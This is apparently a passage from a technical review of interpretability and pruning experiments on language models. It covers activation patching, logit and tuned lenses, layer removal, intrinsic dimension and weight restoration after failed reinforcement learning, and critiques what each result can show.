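The first intervention in the table is called activation patching. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy the hidden state at one layer and position from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers continue. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, applied it to short stories about family relations. Changing "brother" to "father" in a story might change the model's answer from "brother" to "uncle". They then copied single states from the original run into the modified one and calculated

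recovery = (patched − modified) / (original − modified)

where each term is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If this difference is 4 in the original run, −2 in the modified run and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. Negative scores count as zero.

The architecture guarantees full recovery from patching the starting vector of the changed word or the last layer at the last position, so the informative results come from the layers in between. If patching the changed word still works at layer 10, the model has not yet copied the word's content to later positions, or it will later copy that content directly from there to the last position. If patching the last position works at layer 25, the information has already reached that position.

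Patching also needs controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* replaces states with themselves, which should change nothing, and adds random perturbations of equal length to show the effect of any disturbance of that size. It also selects the layers on 128 calibration questions and tests them on 512 others, so the effect cannot come from choosing layers that happened to suit the test questions.

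A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which used both methods to study multiple-choice answering, points out that patching usually treats each state in isolation. If two positions carry the same information, replacing either one may have little effect. Curth and colleagues found a likely case of this in models trained on the family stories. Restoring "brother" at one position had much less effect than the reverse replacement, apparently because the models had already passed more information about the harder relation, "uncle", to later positions. Negative readouts have a similar weakness, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* calls negative readouts in early layers uninformative.

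### Does harder reasoning use more layers?

Curth and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to test whether models use more of their depth on harder problems. Hu and colleagues had concluded that they do not, based on readouts and other measures averaged over many tokens. To control difficulty more tightly, Curth and colleagues used stories that required combining between 2 and 10 family relations, with single-token answers. They tested 100 stories of each length on pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights, here only in the attention layers.

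| Models | Logit lens | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Some larger models reach plausible answers earlier on short stories | Information generally starts to move between positions earlier in longer stories |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | No clear difference between short and long stories | More layers used for longer stories |
| Fully fine-tuned | Accuracy rises later for longer stories | More layers used for longer stories |

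The methods agree on the fully fine-tuned models but disagree on the LoRA ones. LoRA barely changed the depth at which family relations became decodable. But the lens depends on how well the hidden states line up with the unembedding matrix, so the order and timing of the mixing between positions could change without moving the lens curve. Full fine-tuning made the relations decodable in much earlier layers, but it destroyed the models' general language ability and generalized poorly to stories with 11 to 15 relations.

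The evidence for pretrained models is limited. Curth and colleagues ran patching on at most 30 stories per configuration, using only stories in which the changed relation altered the model's top prediction. In longer stories, information left the changed word earlier. It also reached the last position earlier when the stories were only about siblings, but not when the relations were more varied.

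Curth and colleagues also found that the logit lens can read a correct answer from a model's intermediate layers even when the model's output is wrong. In Phi-4-Reasoning, it gave the correct answer for up to 50% of the longest stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank line to be filled in. They suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format is partly responsible.

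### A "hard decision layer" in multiple choice

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, claim that models commit to a multiple-choice answer at one particular layer. They decoded the last position with the logit lens, ranked the option letters at each layer, and looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, with four options per question:

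| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The jump in Qwen is large and occurs at layer 25 on all four datasets. But the definition picks out a layer in any model, however gradual the change, because every curve has a largest step. In Llama, accuracy rises by another 0.14 to 0.17 after the chosen layer on three of the four datasets, so "commit" fits Llama less well than Qwen.

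Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove every layer after the decision layer, up to 43.75% of Llama's total, and keep competitive accuracy. Applying the logit lens at layer 18 is the same operation as removing every later layer, so their readouts already measure the effect on accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the cut would lower Llama's accuracy by about 17 percentage points and barely change Qwen's. Qwen's result depends on the format, though. On another dataset, when the options were labelled with Roman numerals, its accuracy was 0.57 after the decision layer and 0.77 at the end. They warn that pruning could do substantial harm when the format changes.

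They did not intervene on the hidden states, so they have not shown that the decision takes place at this layer. When they fine-tuned Qwen and Llama with LoRA, the layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases, which they take as a sign that it is intrinsic to the architecture. The results on the family stories weaken that inference, because LoRA also left the lens curve in place there, while patching showed a change in how the model combined information.

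A patching experiment could test the claim by running Qwen on two questions, one with answer A and one with answer C, and copying the last position's state from one run to the other. If Qwen selects its answer at layer 25 using information from the options at earlier positions, copying the state after layer 25 should transfer the answer, and copying it after layer 20 should not. If the earlier copy also transfers the answer, the answer was already present in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

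*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) intervenes in this way on a much smaller part of the state. A probe finds a single direction that distinguishes correct options from incorrect ones at the line break after each option. Only the component along that direction is copied into a version of the question with rearranged options or labels, either to the option with the same content or to the one with the same letter. Matching by letter reproduced the original behaviour much more closely. The paper suggests that later attention may use this signal to connect the winning option to its letter. If so, the jump at the last position might mark when the letter arrives there rather than when the model chooses between the options.

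### Choosing a layer for an injection

Researchers can also use a readout to choose a layer for an intervention, then compare that choice with the best layer found by trying them all. Pettyjohn and colleagues did this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. They ran each question with and without the fact stated, and at every layer they subtracted the hidden state without the fact from the hidden state with it. Adding this difference during the run without the fact supplies the missing information.

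Each lens chose a layer in advance: the one where the decoded probability of the correct answer differed most between the two versions. The score is the share of the achievable improvement,

share = (result at the chosen layer − result without injection) / (result at the best layer − result without injection)

At normal strength, the last layer is trivially the best, because adding the full difference there almost recreates the final state of the run in which the fact was stated. Pettyjohn and colleagues therefore also added the difference at two and four times normal strength. This moves the best layer earlier, which makes the task harder for a lens.

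They compared the logit lens with three trained lenses. One is an ordinary tuned lens, and the other two replace its full matrix with the identity plus a low-rank update, which has far fewer parameters. Of the two low-rank lenses, the "top-token" lens is trained to match only the most probable tokens of the final output, while the "sampled" lens is also trained on a random sample of the rest. The table shows the shares for 2WikiMultiHop, a set of multi-step questions. Layers are numbered from 0, so the models' last layers are 31 and 79.

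| Model and strength | Best layer | Sampled lens | Top-token lens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 2× | 19 | 100% | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, 4× | 17 | 61% | 34% | 59% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B, 2× | 78 | 100% | – | – | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B, 4× | 77 | 82% | – | – | 66% |

The logit lens selected the last layer in both models, so it did no better than always injecting there. Only the sampled lens came consistently close to the best layer. Over three training runs on the 8B model, the sampled lens selected layer 18 or 19, while the tuned lens selected layers 22, 24 and 31. Training a lens is therefore not enough to make it select a layer close to the best one. At double strength, the tuned lens in the table did worse than the logit lens.

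The advantage is also narrower than it looks from the percentages. In the 70B model, the sampled lens chose layer 78 and the logit lens layer 79, so the whole difference comes from one layer. On a separate, handwritten set of questions for that model, the sampled lens chose the last layer too, rather than the best one, layer 55. Pettyjohn and colleagues claim the advantage only for injections stronger than normal. They report that the logit lens still finds an effective layer in GPT-2, but 2WikiMultiHop cannot confirm this because stating the missing fact lowered GPT-2's probability of the correct answer.

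The injections clearly affect the output. At the best layer and strength, they raised the probability of the correct answer from 1.3% to 8.3% in the 8B model and from 2.9% to 14.6% in the 70B model. But strong injections also disrupt the output. In the 8B model, injecting at four times normal strength changed the top token in 95% of cases at the last layer and in 83% at the layer chosen using the sampled lens.

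### Where a behaviour is visible and where it can be changed

Pettyjohn and colleagues also used lenses to count toxic words among the top decoded tokens at six kinds of location, such as the inputs and outputs of the feedforward networks, and then subtracted a toxicity direction at each. In Llama 3 8B, the feedforward outputs decoded to the fewest toxic words, but subtracting the direction there reduced the toxicity of the model's text most, by 34%. The feedforward inputs decoded to many toxic words, but subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic.

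Across the six kinds of location, visibility and effectiveness had a rank correlation of −0.43. Six points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result counts against the assumption that interventions work best where the readout is clearest. The best location also varied by model. Intervening on the inputs to attention worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in Llama 3 8B.

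Other results link the readouts more closely to the computation. For each lens, the researchers found the directions whose removal most changed the decoded distribution, then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the final output by an average KL divergence of 0.69 to 0.81, compared with less than 0.01 for random directions. This held for the logit lens as well as the trained lenses. These results agree with Belrose and colleagues' earlier interventions, although a lens can be a poor guide to where an intervention will work best.

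### Removing layers inside the dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues expected their dimension peak to be relevant to pruning, the removal of parts of a model. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) tests the peak by removing one layer at a time and passing the previous layer's output straight to the next. It compares sentences that nest one clause inside another with sentences that join clauses side by side. If the peak reflects the analysis of sentence structure, removing its layers should harm the model's processing of nested sentences more than its processing of the others.

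In four of six models, removing a layer within the peak clearly reduced accuracy. In a Qwen model, the drop specific to nested sentences came just after the peak. In a Gemma model, accuracy dropped late in the peak, but more for sentences with clauses side by side than for nested ones, which is the opposite of the prediction. Accuracy on ambiguous sentences did not depend on particular layers in this way, although removing layers at the beginning or end of the network had strong effects.

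This is the most direct evidence that the peak coincides with important processing, and the comparison between sentence types points to a more specific effect than a general loss of accuracy. It doesn't establish whether the high dimension contributes to that processing. Peaks tend to occur at similar depths, so the drops in accuracy could depend on a layer's depth rather than its dimension. Removing a layer also gives the next layer a state unlike those it received in training, which can cause errors unrelated to the missing layer's normal role.

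Earlier pruning studies show that models can do without many of their layers, at least after some repair. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removes the block of layers whose input and output states point in the most similar directions, then lightly fine-tunes the remaining model to restore performance. A simpler rule, removing layers from the second-to-last backwards, worked nearly as well after this repair. But fine-tuning can teach other layers to take over a missing function, so good performance afterwards doesn't show that the original model made no use of the removed layers.

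### Keeping fewer dimensions

A dimension measure of 10 might suggest that the model works with ten numbers per state. Projection tests a version of this idea by keeping each state's components along k chosen directions, discarding the rest, and letting the model continue. *SliceGPT* (2024) describes a pruning method that builds such a reduction into the weights, using principal components of the hidden states.

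The choice of which directions to keep matters. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the output, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 and raises a logit by 50 per unit. Keeping only the first preserves 99.99% of the variance but removes everything that affects the prediction.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found a less extreme version of this in a trained language model. Moving hidden states along the directions with the most variance changed the output less than moving them the same distance along random directions. The rest of the network needed about 256 dimensions at layer 0, and about 384 from layer 3 onward, to keep perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) within 15% of its normal value. The number needed did not fall in the later layers, though it would have if a falling dimension curve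 meant that the model needed fewer directions there.

These figures are consistent with intrinsic dimensions of 10 to 40, because projection keeps a flat subspace and the states may lie on a curved surface. But the experiment shows that a low intrinsic dimension does not by itself imply that a small number of directions is sufficient.

The researchers ranked directions by their average effect on the output, estimated with derivatives of the later layers averaged over positions, but the directions this selected were no better than principal components. Their explanation is that the relevant directions differ from one position to another, and averaging hides the difference. Picozzi's Fisher predictions, which were accurate for small changes, used a separate derivative for each text.

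A model can still depend on coordinates with large values. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that BERT-family models are highly sensitive to removing one or two coordinates with unusually large parameters, and compares this with removing other coordinates at random. A model with this sensitivity can also respond weakly to pushes along high-variance directions. If a coordinate normally varies between 0 and 100, a push of 1 is negligible, but setting it to zero can be a drastic change.

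A dimension profile can also guide the design of new models. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted the principal components needed to reconstruct the values inside each feedforward network. Across 58 models, the count was usually highest in the middle layers. Kim then tested whether models work better when a fixed number of parameters is divided unevenly across layers. In tests based on four of the models, the benefit was larger where the original profile was more uneven. This suggests that the profile contains useful information about capacity, but four models are a small sample, and a benefit in a newly trained model does not show how the original model uses its dimensions.

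### Restoring weights after training goes wrong

Gan and colleagues combined a dimension measure, readouts of the final output and an intervention on the weights in a study of failed reinforcement learning. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to operate simple web pages from examples, then trained it further with GRPO, a method that favours attempts with above-average rewards. No setting reliably improved the model on tasks it had largely mastered, and higher learning rates made it worse. They computed the effective rank on a fixed set of 1,999 states at layer 35, the deepest they measured, and compared the models' next-token predictions on the same inputs:

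| Model | Success rate | Effective rank | Top token unchanged | Prediction entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49% | 9.2 | 100% | about 0.01 |
| Medium learning rate | 33% | 1.2 | 7–50% | 7.2–10.3 |
| High learning rate | 0% | 13.9 | 0% | 0.17–9.04 |

The most damaged model has the highest effective rank, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that a model works. Entropy is also an unreliable indicator. In runs with a penalty for moving away from the original model, entropy rose to between 4.9 and 7.7, but the top token never changed. One of these runs had the same outcome as the original model in all 55 test episodes, because the model always chose its top token.

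To locate the damage, Gan and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time to its values before GRPO and retested the model on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The original model solved 37% of these:

| Restored weights | Medium learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0% |
| Random selection, average of 24 draws | 19% | 0% |
| Embedding | 14% | 0% |
| Attention | 37% | 0% |
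| Feedforward networks | 40% | 3% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

In the medium case, restoring either the attention weights or the feedforward networks was enough to recover performance. The embedding had changed more than any other group, yet restoring it barely helped, so the size of a weight change was a poor indicator of its importance. The random selections show that undoing just any large set of changes would not have worked. At the high learning rate, restoring no single group was enough, so the damage was spread across the network. The percentages come from only 35 episodes, so the difference between 37% and 40% is a single episode.

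The experiment shows which weights caused the failure, but it doesn't show that the fall in effective rank caused it. Gan and colleagues report no effective rank for the repaired models, so it is unclear whether the rank recovered along with performance. Results from their 8-billion-parameter model make it less likely that the fall in rank played a causal role. At one learning rate, the model's effective rank fell from 13.6 to 1.9, while the top token stayed the same for 95% of states. At the highest learning rate, the rank rose to 19.6 and the top token changed for every state.

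A single dominant direction might have lowered the larger model's rank without affecting its predictions. One could test this by removing that direction and recomputing the rank. To test whether the loss of rank does harm, one could compress the healthy 4-billion-parameter model's layer-35 states until their effective rank is 1.2, then measure how often the model still completes its tasks. The method of compression would matter, because shrinking the weaker directions can produce the same rank as stretching the strongest one but affect the output very differently.
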